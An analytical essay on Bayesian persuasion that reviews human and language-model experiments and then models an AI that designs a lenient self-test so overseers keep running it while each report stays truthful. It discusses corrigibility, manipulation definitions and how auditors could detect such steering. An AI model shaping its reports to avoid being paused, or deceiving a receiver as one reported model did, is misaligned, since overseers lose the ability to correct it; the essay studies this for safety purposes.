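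## Experiments with people and with language models

The prosecutor gets his 60 convictions only if he can find the best test and the judge applies Bayes's rule exactly. Economists have checked both assumptions by paying people to play the two roles. Most senders use commitment in the direction the theory predicts, but many use it badly and some seem not to use it at all. Computer scientists have since put language models in both roles. They have mostly measured whether the models change minds, which takes a different skill from choosing a good reporting rule.

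### An urn with three balls

The fullest laboratory test is *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019). A ball is drawn at random from an urn holding two blue balls and one red ball. The receiver guesses its colour and earns $2 if she is right. The sender earns $2 if she guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. The sender is in the same position as the prosecutor, with a red ball corresponding to a guilty defendant and a prior of 1/3 instead of 0.3.

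The sender first announces a plan by moving sliders on a screen to set how often he will send each of three messages, "red", "blue" or a blank, for a red ball and for a blue one. He then sees the ball and may privately revise the plan for that colour. With probability *ρ* the message comes from the announced plan, and otherwise from the revised one. The receiver sees the announced plan but not the revision, and says what she would guess after each message. So *ρ* represents the sender's credibility, like that of a laboratory that sometimes gives way to pressure. Fréchette and colleagues set it at 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and left out the revision when it was 1.

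The experiment combined each level of commitment with two kinds of message. The sender could say anything about any ball when messages were unverifiable, but had to either report its true color or send the blank when they were verifiable. This made six treatments, with 384 New York University students. Each student kept one role for 25 paid rounds, had a new partner each round and saw the full outcome afterwards. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, when the students had had time to learn the game.

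As in the courtroom, more commitment should make senders more informative when their messages are unverifiable and less informative when they are verifiable. At full commitment, both kinds of message should lead to the same guesses. A sender with unverifiable messages should say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A sender with verifiable messages can't call a blue ball red, so he should instead send the blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones. In both cases, the receiver who gets that message thinks red is exactly 50 percent likely. If she breaks ties in his favour, she guesses red two-thirds of the time.

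When *ρ* is 0.8 and messages are unverifiable, the sender should announce a plan to say "red" for only 3/8 of the blue balls, to allow for his own revisions. The prosecutor made the same kind of allowance for the weak laboratory.

### How much the senders revealed

To measure how informative a sender was, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make from his messages. The correlation is 0 if the messages never help her and 1 if she always guesses correctly. Using an imaginary receiver keeps the real receivers' mistakes out of the measure.

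| | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.8 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Both rows of results move in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. As commitment rose from its lowest to its highest level, senders with unverifiable messages made 68 percent of the predicted change, and those with verifiable messages made 26 percent.

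The revision stage shows what senders are tempted to do without commitment. With unverifiable messages and *ρ* at 0.8, the announced plans had an average informativeness of 0.43. After senders saw the ball, their revised plans averaged only 0.02, because they mostly switched to saying "red" about blue balls. With verifiable messages, revision raised the average from 0.83 to 0.99, because senders who had planned to send a blank for a red ball now preferred to prove that it was red.

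The results fit the theory worst at full commitment, where the two kinds of message should be equally informative. The observed figures are 0.77 when information is hard to misreport and 0.34 when it is not. Fréchette and colleagues take this as a new argument for making misreporting hard, because it made communication more informative even where, given full commitment, it should have had no effect.

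However, the correlation makes the senders with unverifiable messages look less informative than they were. A message that raises the probability of red to 49 percent does not raise it, because a Bayesian receiver still guesses blue. Fréchette and colleagues also report how far apart the receiver's average beliefs should be after a red ball and after a blue one. At full commitment, the best plan produces a difference of 0.25. Senders with unverifiable messages produced 0.30, and those with verifiable messages produced 0.69. The unverifiable senders therefore revealed slightly more than they should have overall, but some revealed almost nothing, so others must have revealed more than they needed to. The gap between the two kinds of message appears on both measures.

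### Senders who ignore their commitment

Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *commitment blindness*. A commitment-blind sender announces the plan he would follow if nothing bound him. With unverifiable messages, he says "red" about every ball, and the receiver learns nothing. With verifiable messages, he proves that each red ball is red and sends a blank for every blue one, so she learns the color of every ball. The same mistake therefore makes his messages less informative in the first case and more informative in the second.

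They looked for such senders in the treatments with *ρ* at 0.8, where the same person chooses both with and without commitment. A computer program sorted the plans into four groups by similarity. With unverifiable messages, 46 percent of the plans were close to the theoretical best and 30 percent were commitment-blind. With verifiable messages, 23 percent were close to the best and 33 percent were commitment-blind. The groups seem to reflect lasting habits, since a typical sender's plans fell into the same group more than 80 percent of the time.

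A dislike of lying probably explains part of the pattern. In the verifiable treatment, another 22 percent of plans told the truth about every ball, and these were as informative as the blind ones. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because it would have made senders with unverifiable messages more informative than predicted. Receivers' mistakes don't account for the gap either. If every sender had responded as well as possible to receivers' actual behavior, informativeness at full commitment would have been 0.75 with verifiable messages and 0.60 with unverifiable ones. That difference is only about a third of the observed gap, and 0.60 is above the predicted level, whereas the observed figure was below it.

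Fréchette and colleagues also estimated a model in which both sides make random mistakes, but make costly ones less often. It reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model's senders could choose only among typical plans that the program had found in each treatment's data, so part of the gap was built into the model. The direct comparison of announced and revised plans is better evidence. The version published in *Econometrica*, *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), keeps commitment blindness as the explanation.

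Senders who tell the receiver nothing mostly hurt themselves, giving up nearly all their winnings. The receiver can still guess blue every time and earn $1.33 a round on average, the same as she would earn under the sender's theoretically best plan.

### How the receivers responded

The receivers took commitment into account. When *ρ* was 0.2, an announced plan that would have made "red" convincing had little effect on their guesses. They were right to give it little weight, because the message probably came from a revision. When *ρ* was 1, they guessed red more often when the plan and the message together gave stronger evidence for red.

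Receivers didn't follow Bayes's rule closely, though. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in their *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, examined this in a simpler treatment with 70 people, full commitment and no blank message. A Bayesian receiver should guess red whenever its probability is at least a half. These receivers guessed red only 57 percent of the time when the probability was above a half, and 11 percent of the time when it was below. The word itself also swayed them. At probabilities of at least a half, they guessed red 62 percent of the time after the message "red" but only 38 percent after the message "blue". A few guessed blue even when the message made it almost certain that the ball was red.

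Most receivers were consistent, each applying their own threshold for guessing red. Fréchette and colleagues estimated the threshold that best explained each receiver's guesses, and for 89 percent of receivers it explained more than 80 percent of their guesses. A quarter of the thresholds were within 5 percentage points of the threshold a Bayesian's guesses would have produced. The other receivers required too much or too little evidence before guessing red.

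Such differences change the sender's best plan. The theoretically best plan leaves a Bayesian receiver exactly indifferent, so it fails to convince one who is slightly more sceptical. In the main treatment with unverifiable messages and full commitment, the plan that would have earned most against the real receivers has an informativeness of 0.60, which means calling about 37 percent of blue balls red instead of the theoretical half. A sender facing strangers has to leave a margin, much as the prosecutor does when the judge learns his rule from experience. He still does best by revealing part of what he knows. Revealing everything would have earned him less, and revealing nothing would have earned him least.

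### A receiver who is harder to persuade

In the theory, a more demanding receiver gets better evidence. Fréchette and colleagues tested this in another treatment, with full commitment, unverifiable messages and 72 new participants. The receiver still earned $2 for correctly guessing blue, but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red. She should therefore guess red only if its probability is at least 3/4. The sender's prize rose to $3, so his best plan would still earn him $1.33 on average.

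Under that plan, the sender reports "red" for every red ball and for one blue ball in six. The difference between the receiver's average beliefs after red and blue balls should rise from 0.25 to 0.63. The senders gave the demanding receiver more information, but they raised the difference only from 0.30 to 0.42, about a third of the increase they should have made. Some used a plan that would have worked well in the original game but was not informative enough for this one.

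The comparison helps answer the common objection that participants in such experiments are merely confused. The sliders, messages and timing were the same in both treatments, so confusion alone can't explain why senders revealed more when the receiver became harder to persuade.

### Simpler tasks

In other experiments, the sender's task is easier and senders perform better. Nguyen's 2017 study, which Fréchette and colleagues summarise, gave senders an intuitive screen and a short menu of reporting rules. A large fraction chose the rule that was best given how the receivers behaved, which revealed part of the information. A 2019 experiment by Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov built some features of the best rule into the task. The senders' choices were close to the theoretical best on average, and senders gained more from the receivers by choosing what information to provide than by offering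 them money.

Even removing the blank message, which senders didn't need, helped. In the two-message treatment, 63.5 percent of plans were roughly the best response to the receivers, compared with 44 percent when the blank was available. People seem to recognise a good reporting rule more easily than they can construct one. A prosecutor with years of trial experience, or a firm that can hire an economist, may be closer to Nguyen's senders than to a student using sliders to construct a rule.

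Au and Li also simplified the receiver's job by having senders choose the receiver's posteriors directly, so nobody had to apply Bayes's rule. They still found behaviour at odds with the standard theory, which they had extended to allow for reciprocity, so errors in updating are probably not the only reason people depart from the model.

### What the theory says about biased receivers

Economists have several formulas for people who update incorrectly. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, set out the main ones. In *affine distortion*, the receiver ends up somewhere between the correct posterior and a fixed reference belief:

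her posterior = *χ* × (reference belief) + (1 − *χ*) × (correct posterior)

If the reference belief is her prior, she is conservative and moves too little. *Grether's model* instead changes the weights in Bayes's rule. With two states it can be written in odds:

her odds of guilt = (prior odds)^*α* × (probability of the report if guilty ÷ probability if innocent)^*β*

Bayes's rule is the case where both exponents are 1. An *α* below 1 means she underweights how common guilt is to begin with, and a *β* below 1 means she underweights the evidence.

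If the prosecutor knows the judge's bias, he can adjust his test to it. His best test still incriminates every guilty defendant. The number of innocent ones he can add depends on how she updates:

| How the judge updates | Innocent with "g" | Convictions | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Moves halfway from her prior (*χ* = 0.5) | 13 | 43 | 87 |
| Makes too little of the evidence (*β* = 0.5) | 13 | 43 | 87 |
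| Neglects the prior (*α* = 0.5) | 46 | 76 | 54 |

The two judges who react weakly benefit from their mistake, because the prosecutor has to bring them stronger evidence. The judge who neglects the prior would do better to ignore the prosecutor and acquit everyone, since she would then be right 70 times out of 100. If a conservative judge's *χ* is above 5/7, even proof of guilt leaves her belief that the defendant is guilty below a half, so the prosecutor gets no convictions.

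De Clippel and Zhang show in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that conservative people are not always harder to steer. As Cheng and colleagues describe the result, if each updating rule turns different correct posteriors into different beliefs, then no two rules can be ranked in the same order for every persuasion problem.

The lobbyist from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose his ideal policy moves half as far as the public interest does. A politician who follows Bayes's rule then responds to the truth more strongly than he would like, and every study is equally good for him. A politician who moves only halfway from her prior to the Bayesian belief responds as strongly as he would like. He now strictly prefers to tell her everything, and he does better than he could with the rational politician, even though the same bias reduces the prosecutor's convictions by 17.

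### Language models that change minds

A sender can be persuasive without a good reporting rule, or any fixed rule. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measured how well seven language models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, could win another model's support for a claim. The 475 claims came from online debates and earlier persuasion research. The receiver, a small model called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support) before and after each attempt.

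A single message moved the receiver very little. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average gain of 0.23 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.06. Over three rounds the gains were larger, at 1.27 points for DeepSeek-R1, 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o. All three models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

Cheng and You then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving the receiver towards the claim. Over three rounds its average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also improved with receivers it hadn't trained with. A single message from the trained model moved one of these, Mistral-7B, by 1.45 points, but the untrained model had already moved it by 1.21, and DeepSeek-R1 moved it by only 1.48. With one message, the choice of receiver affected the gain far more than the sender's skill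 did.

The sender in these tests did not commit to a rule that the receiver knew. In the training set-up, the sender is told the true state and can then write any message, while the receiver sees the message but not the policy behind it. That is closer to cheap talk than to the prosecutor's investigation. The steady movement towards the sender's side is also a sign that something other than Bayesian persuasion is causing it. If a rational receiver knew the rule and her position rose in proportion to her belief, like the fine in the earlier example, her position wouldn't shift on average.

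Cheng and You report patterns that they consider consistent with the theory. Gains were generally larger when the receiver began with medium or high confidence in the claim, and the stronger models varied their messages more from round to round. But almost any account of persuasion would predict little movement from a firm opponent, and variety in wording is only a rough measure of how much a message reveals. Cheng and You did not compare any model's choices with the best available rule, so the results show that some models persuade better than others, but not how well the models design information.

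Cheng, Shen and colleagues mainly studied receivers. They used trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. In one trial from 1800, Ann Griffiths accused George Gowens of snatching a banknote from her, and the defence questioned whether she had been sober. A language model split each trial into pieces of evidence and rated their strength. Six other models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Llama, then took the role of the court and read the evidence in three instalments.

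Under Bayes's rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference once the court has seen all of it. Yet even when told to follow Bayes's rule, all six models convicted more readily when the strongest evidence against the defendant came first. The larger models could also imitate particular biases on request. With the prosecution's best evidence first, GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases after the first instalment when told to follow Bayes's rule, but in only 26 percent when told to use affine distortion. The smallest model was erratic. Training on the formulas brought three small models' beliefs about 26.5 percent closer to the beliefs they were meant to imitate, for bias strengths not used in training.

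The receiver tests had no strategic sender, because the experimenters fixed the order of the evidence. In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the same three small models as prosecutors. Models trained against a mixture of biased courts changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against Bayesian courts, even when GPT-5-mini acted as the court. They learned to stress causal links, answer objections in advance and handle weak evidence carefully.

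These are an advocate's skills. In the game Cheng and colleagues define, the court eventually sees all the evidence, so the prosecutor can choose only how to present it. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses what the receiver can find out but not how it is presented.

### Language models that search for a rule

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, came closest to testing the Bayesian persuasion model itself. They had language models play the courtroom example, the police patrols and a third standard problem, in which a professor writes recommendation letters. One student in three is strong. An employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. The numbers are the same as for the urn, so the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones.

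In this version, the model playing the professor was given a detailed description of a student and wrote a real letter about them. Its reporting rule was a set of instructions about how to write, such as what tone to take. To imitate commitment, Li and colleagues copied the key parts of these instructions into the employer's prompt. This gave the employer partial information about the rule, but unlike the judge, who knows the exact rate, it had to work out how often a professor with those instructions would praise a weak student.

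The models found their rules with the help of a search program. It started with a few sets of instructions for each side, calculated how well each did against the others, used a language model to propose better ones and repeated the process. When Li and colleagues reduced each letter to a plain "recommend" or "don't recommend", the search came close to the known solutions. After ten repetitions, either side could have gained only about 0.1 by switching to its best response, compared with the prosecutor's best average payoff of 0.6. Results were slightly worse with ordinary letters.

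Li and colleagues found that models with safety training struggled to hide or blur the facts, so the researchers had another model assess how well each message concealed them and send it back for revision. The safety-trained models were reliably honest about strong students and guilty defendants, as the sender's best rule requires. A version of Llama 3 without that training was sometimes dishonest even about these cases, although honesty would have been in the sender's interest.

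When Li and colleagues took the sender's instructions out of the receiver's prompt, the rate at which the sender misdescribed bad cases hardly changed. This fits poorly with the theory, since the prosecutor in the courtroom example wins no convictions without commitment. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender who plays repeatedly keeps his word to protect his reputation. Another possibility is that the search itself gave the sender a reason not to praise everyone, even without commitment. It penalised senders whose recommendations the receiver would rather not follow, as the obedience constraint requires, and removing that penalty changed the results substantially.

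The study is therefore good evidence that a search program can use language models to find nearly optimal rules, but much weaker evidence that a model would choose such a rule on its own. The two models that passed the textbook problems in *Information Bargaining* don't settle whether a model would do so, because solving a stated problem is different from adopting the solution in practice.

In Li and colleagues' last set of games, the sender faced the same receiver over several rounds, with a full record of past play. The sender tended to be honest at first, then found that deception benefited him. When he deceived her too often, the receiver retaliated by ignoring him, and he settled on deceiving her only occasionally.

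## When an interested AI chooses its own reporting rule

Suppose an AI system reports to the people who oversee it and has a stake in what they decide. If it can choose each message after seeing the facts, it can choose whichever serves it best. The sender in Li and colleagues' repeated games had that freedom and settled on occasional deception. One possible safeguard is to remove that freedom by requiring the AI to fix a reporting rule before any case arises, show its overseers the rule, and then pass on whatever the rule produces.

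The prosecutor worked under the same conditions and got twice as many convictions as full disclosure would have given him. An AI that writes its own reporting rule could use that rule in the same way.

### Why reports matter for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist correction, since, for example, it can't finish its task once someone has switched it off. A corrigible system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

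The ban on manipulation belongs in the definition because an off switch is of little use if the AI controls whether anyone wants to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats shutdown as a narrower problem than corrigibility and sets non-deception aside, but it still requires that the AI not try to prevent shutdown requests. An AI that obeys every shutdown request can still make such requests less frequent by limiting what its overseers learn.

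An AI that is required to tell the truth can still steer the human by choosing a lenient test. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five ranked goals: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. He sets the weights so that no gain on the task can outweigh a lie. The AI scores +1 for truthfulness if every sentence it says is true of the world and of what it has observed, and −1 otherwise. "The self-test came out green" therefore scores +1 whenever the test did come out green, however lenient it was. Saying nothing also scores +1. Nayebi's model takes the AI's observations as given, so it doesn't cover an AI that designs its own test.

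### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI system tests itself for a serious fault and reports "green" or "red" to its overseers, who then either run it or pause it. The probability of a fault is 0.3. The overseers lose 4 points if they run a faulty system, 1 if they pause a sound one, and none if they decide correctly. If the chance of a fault is *p*, their expected loss is 4*p* from running the system and 1 − *p* from pausing it, so they run it only if *p* is at most 0.2. With no report, they pause it. The AI gets 1 point if it is run and 0 if it is paused, whether or not it is faulty.

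The courtroom formula *p*/*t* applies here, with "sound" as the favourable state. The prior probability that the system is sound is 0.7, and the overseers need it to be at least 0.8. The AI can therefore get them to run it in 0.7/0.8, or 87.5 percent, of cases. Its best rule always shows green when it is sound. When it is faulty, the rule shows red with probability 5/12 and green with probability 7/12. In 1,000 cases, 300 of them faulty, the results are these:

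| Reporting rule | Faults flagged | Chance of a fault after green | Times the system runs | Total cost to overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | no green reports | 0 | 700 |
| Full disclosure | 300 | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| The AI's best rule | 125 | 0.20 | 875 | 700 |
| The AI's best rule if it must flag 90 percent of faults | 270 | 0.04 | 730 | 120 |

Under the AI's best rule, 175 of the 875 green reports are about faulty systems. That is exactly 20 percent, the highest share at which the overseers will still run a system after a green report. They lose 700 in total from the 175 faulty runs, or 0.7 per case. Pausing every system would have led to the same loss, so the reports leave them no better off. Yachbes and Tardos find that a user also gains nothing when an AI steers their answers to many independent yes-or-no questions.

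If the overseers require the rule to flag 90 percent of faults, the AI flags exactly 90 percent. It then runs in 73 percent of cases, at an average loss of 0.12. The requirement doesn't change what the AI wants, but it reduces the AI's runs by 145 and the overseers' total loss by 580.

### What the fixed rule removes and what it leaves

The fixed rule removes several ways to mislead people. The AI can't report red as green, keep quiet about a fault when the overseers seem busy, or give a lenient overseer a different account from a strict one. The overseers also know before the first report that 7 faults in 12 will pass, so they can object to that figure or refuse to use the system.

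The AI can still choose the rate, though, and it chooses 7/12 because any higher rate would make the overseers pause it. Yudkowsky (2016) warns about this kind of calculation in *User maximization*. If an AI picks a policy by maximising something, and the user's response varies with the policy, its designers have in effect told it to optimise the user. For example, an AI that aims to maximise the chance that it carries out its instructions has a reason to get the user to give it easier ones.

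Soares and colleagues make a related argument against adding penalties for deception to an AI's goals. If the AI still gains from changing its programmers' beliefs, a penalty only gives it a reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. A ban on choosing individual messages has the same weakness. The AI in the example still gains from every run, so it uses its one remaining choice, the design of the test.

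A fixed rule that the AI chooses may even leave the overseers worse off than no rule at all. Suppose nothing binds the AI, but it knows its own condition and the overseers know that it can prove when it is sound. They then make the right decision every time, as in the courtroom with verifiable evidence. Under the rule the AI chooses, they pay 700, the same as if it could say anything and they ignored it.

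If the overseers write the rule instead, and the self-test can detect every fault, they choose full disclosure and incur no loss, even though the AI wants to run as much as before. Taking the choice away from the AI isn't enough, because a developer who earns money only when the system runs would choose the same lenient test. Collina and colleagues mostly treat the companies that build AI models as the strategic parties, but note that the same analysis applies if AI systems train other AI systems. In either case, the overseers need whoever writes the rule to bear enough of the losses from missed faults.

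A guarantee that the AI benefits people on average would not rule out the lenient test. Nayebi proves such a guarantee for his design using three conditions from Carey and Everitt. The AI must shut down when told to, the human must switch it off whenever the message makes that the better choice, and shutting it down at once must have a value of at least zero on the prior. In the example, suppose a pause is worth 0, running a sound system +1 and running a faulty one −4. The AI with the lenient test meets all three conditions, and its average benefit is 0.7 × 1 − 0.175 × 4, which is zero. Full disclosure would be worth 0.7. Nayebi's AI would have no reason to choose the lenient test, because its payoff from the task is the same as the human's, but an AI with a different payoff could choose it and still satisfy the guarantee.

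### Whether this is manipulation

Manipulation by AI has no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements that earlier definitions draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so can increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues trace incentives with a diagram of the AI's decisions, what they affect, and its reward. In the example, the reporting rule affects what the overseers believe, their belief affects whether they run the system, and running it brings the reward. Fixing the rule in advance makes the AI's decision happen earlier but does not remove this path.

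*Intent* is harder to define for a machine. On one account that Carroll and colleagues review, a system roughly intends an action if it had alternatives and rated none of them higher. The AI in the example intends its rule in this sense, but not any particular green report, because by the time it reports, the rule leaves it no alternative.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the AI is trying to influence them. The published rule isn't covert. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. If the overseers could have demanded a stricter test but chose not to, they arguably assented. Their assent is less clear if the only alternative was no report at all. But coercion doesn't fit well either, because Carroll and colleagues describe it as leaving someone only one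 acceptable choice, and the overseers lose nothing by pausing after a green report.

Whether the AI's report harms the overseers depends on what it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. The overseers pay 700 with or without the report, so by this standard it doesn't harm them, but they would be much better off with full disclosure.

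Under some recent definitions, the AI would not be manipulating its overseers if they understood its reporting rule. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but notes that researchers disagree about where manipulation begins.

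Other work puts more weight on whether people know the AI's goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes transparent goals in its account of rational persuasion. An AI could publish its reporting rule without revealing its goal. To interpret a green report, the overseers need to know how often faults pass, but not why the AI chose that rate.

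*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely. The example supports that warning, at least where the concern is corrigibility. Everyone can read the AI's rule, yet it still leads the overseers to run 175 faulty systems they would have paused if they had known the facts.

The example also shows a limit of detecting manipulation by changes in people's beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses this measure, following an experiment in which AI agents with hidden incentives gave everyday advice. It suits conversations in which an AI persuades someone. But by Bayes plausibility, the overseers' average belief stays at 0.3 whatever rule the AI chooses, so an auditor who looked only for an average shift would find none. Counting the faults that passed would be better.

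### Whether the overseers can discount the report

The overseers know that the AI wants to run, but like the judge, they gain nothing by discounting its reports. The 20 percent chance of a fault after a green report already accounts for the test's leniency, and if they pause every system, they still lose 700.

They would gain by committing to a stricter threshold before the AI chose its rule, just as a judge would gain by committing first. If they committed to running the system only when the chance of a fault was about 4 percent or less, the AI would choose the test in the last row of the table.

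Extra suspicion does make sense if the AI knew whether it was faulty before it chose the test. The prosecutor didn't know whether the defendant was guilty when he chose his test, but an AI may be able to inspect itself. A sound AI loses nothing by choosing a conclusive test, so the overseers could reasonably treat the choice of a lenient one as a sign of a fault. If they do, sound systems will choose the conclusive test, and faulty ones will be identified whichever test they choose. The AI can rely on its 175 extra runs only if it has to commit to a test before it knows whether it is faulty.

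Overseers who don't know the rule are in much more danger. If they hear that the AI reports truthfully and assume that green means sound, the AI can choose a test that always shows green and report the result truthfully. They then run all 1,000 systems and lose 1,200 on the 300 faulty ones, far more than if they had ignored the reports. A promise of truthful reporting can therefore do harm unless it comes with the test's error rates.

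### If the AI partly shares the overseers' interests

An AI may also care about its overseers' losses. Suppose it still gets 1 from each run but loses *w* for every unit they lose. A faulty run then brings it 1 − 4*w*, while a pause brings it nothing. If *w* is above 1/4, the AI prefers to be paused when it is faulty, so it chooses full disclosure. If *w* is below 1/4, it chooses the same lenient test as an AI that doesn't care about them. Raising *w* from 0 to 0.2 therefore doesn't help the overseers, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 gets them full disclosure. Overseers who know only that an AI cares about them to some extent can't tell which test it would choose.

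Even an AI with exactly the same interests as its overseers may not always let them decide. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a human and an AI who share one payoff but see different facts. In their example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

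| Shared payoff if the code runs | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the person's best policy is to approve only when she has the new version, which gives them an average payoff of 1. Their average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. Under this plan, which is the best one, a perfectly loyal AI runs code without asking her half the time.

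If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that more communication never lowers the shared payoff, but they also find that when the AI can send only limited information, letting it communicate may make it defer less often. An AI that shares the human's interests has no reason to shade its report, but it may still not leave the final decision to her.

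Another approach is to remove the AI's stake in the decision. Soares and colleagues show that an AI that values shutdown too little will give up some value to make shutdown less likely, and one that values it too much will give up some to bring it about. In the example, suppose that arranging the lenient test reduces the value of each run by a fiftieth. The AI will still prefer that test to full disclosure unless a pause is worth at least nine-tenths as much as a run. If a pause and a run are worth the same, and arranging the lenient test doesn't reduce the value of a run, every test gives the AI the same payoff. It then has no reason to either hide or reveal faults, so someone else has to choose the test.

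### Whether an AI can commit to a rule that people know

Collina and colleagues treat the release of a language model as a form of commitment. Its developer fixes the model's weights and deploys that version. Treating this as commitment is reasonable as long as the version stays in use, because the weights are the numbers that determine how likely the model is to give each response to a given input.

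But the people who use the model also have to know its rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), a decision-maker uses an algorithm to assess people and recommends actions to them. The paper assumes that the decision-maker announces the recommendation policy before training the algorithm. Nobody can simply read such a policy off a language model's weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that even the designers of opaque systems don't fully understand how those systems behave.

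The overseers could instead estimate the rule by planting known faults and counting how many the AI flags. A hundred planted faults would easily distinguish an AI that flags 42 percent from one that flags 90 percent. Distinguishing 85 percent from 90 percent with reasonable confidence would take several hundred. The estimate is useful only if the AI treats planted faults like real ones.

Imperfect commitment doesn't necessarily protect the overseers. The formula for a laboratory that sometimes gives way to pressure implies that the AI keeps all its extra runs as long as the overseers believe that at least 5/12 of its reports come from the announced rule.

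The model also assumes that the AI and its overseers agree on how common faults are, and that the overseers know how large a loss a faulty run would cause. Mistakes about either lead to large losses under the AI's best rule, because it leaves no safety margin. If the overseers think 30 percent of systems are faulty when the true figure is 40 percent, the AI's test passes about 233 faulty systems in every 1,000, for a loss of 933, compared with 600 if the overseers had paused everything. If they are right about the 30 percent but a faulty run causes a loss of 6 instead of 4, they lose 1,050 instead of 700. With a test that flags 90 percent of faults, the same mistakes would lead to losses of only 160 and 180.

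### Rules that nobody chose

The prosecutor works out his best test, but an AI may never make such a calculation. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* claims that an advanced AI will by default have an incentive to influence its users whenever its goals depend on what they do. Carroll and colleagues caution that a system with such an incentive may not act on it, for instance because it has had too little training. The experiments with language models don't settle whether an AI would work out its best rule, because a search program found the near-optimal rules.

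However, training can favour a lenient test even if no one plans it. Suppose a developer builds four versions of the AI in the example, which flag 90, 60, 42 and 20 percent of faults, and keeps whichever version the overseers run most often. They run the first three in 73, 82 and about 87 percent of cases. They never run the fourth, because it misses too many faults for them to trust its green reports. The developer keeps the version that flags 42 percent, almost exactly the rate a calculating AI would have chosen.

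Real training rewards many things at once, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the optimal rule, but it can still push a system toward that rule. Carroll and colleagues give the example of language models that learn from human approval. Such a model has an incentive to win approval by any available means, which may be one reason models sometimes sound authoritative when they are wrong. An AI may therefore have learned a rule that steers its overseers even if it has no intention of steering them.

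### Wording and changing goals

The model leaves out much of what people mean by persuasion. In the example, a green report matters only because of how often it appears when the system is sound and when it is faulty. Real reports also have tone and emphasis. Carroll and colleagues observe that someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about recent crashes that really happened. They also mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may persuade people without telling them anything new but aren't clearly manipulative.

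An AI that can write its own explanations may therefore exceed the model's limit of 87.5 percent. If a well-written argument led the overseers to accept a 30 percent chance of a fault instead of 20 percent, they would run all 1,000 systems without any test, at a cost of 1,200. A fixed rule that allows only "red" and "green" leaves no room for such arguments. But overseers who need to repair a fault want to know what it is, and the more the AI may say, the harder it is to specify its rule in advance.

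The model also treats the overseers' goals as fixed. The forum essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that this is a general weakness of game theory as a guide to manipulation, because people can change one another's goals in both good and bad ways. Even true information can change what someone wants. The essay reviews several attempts to distinguish good counsel from manipulation and finds none of them adequate. One would penalise an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been had the AI done nothing. A similar penalty on changes in the overseers' decisions would count against full disclosure, because it leads them to run 700 systems they would otherwise have paused, so the AI would do best to say nothing.

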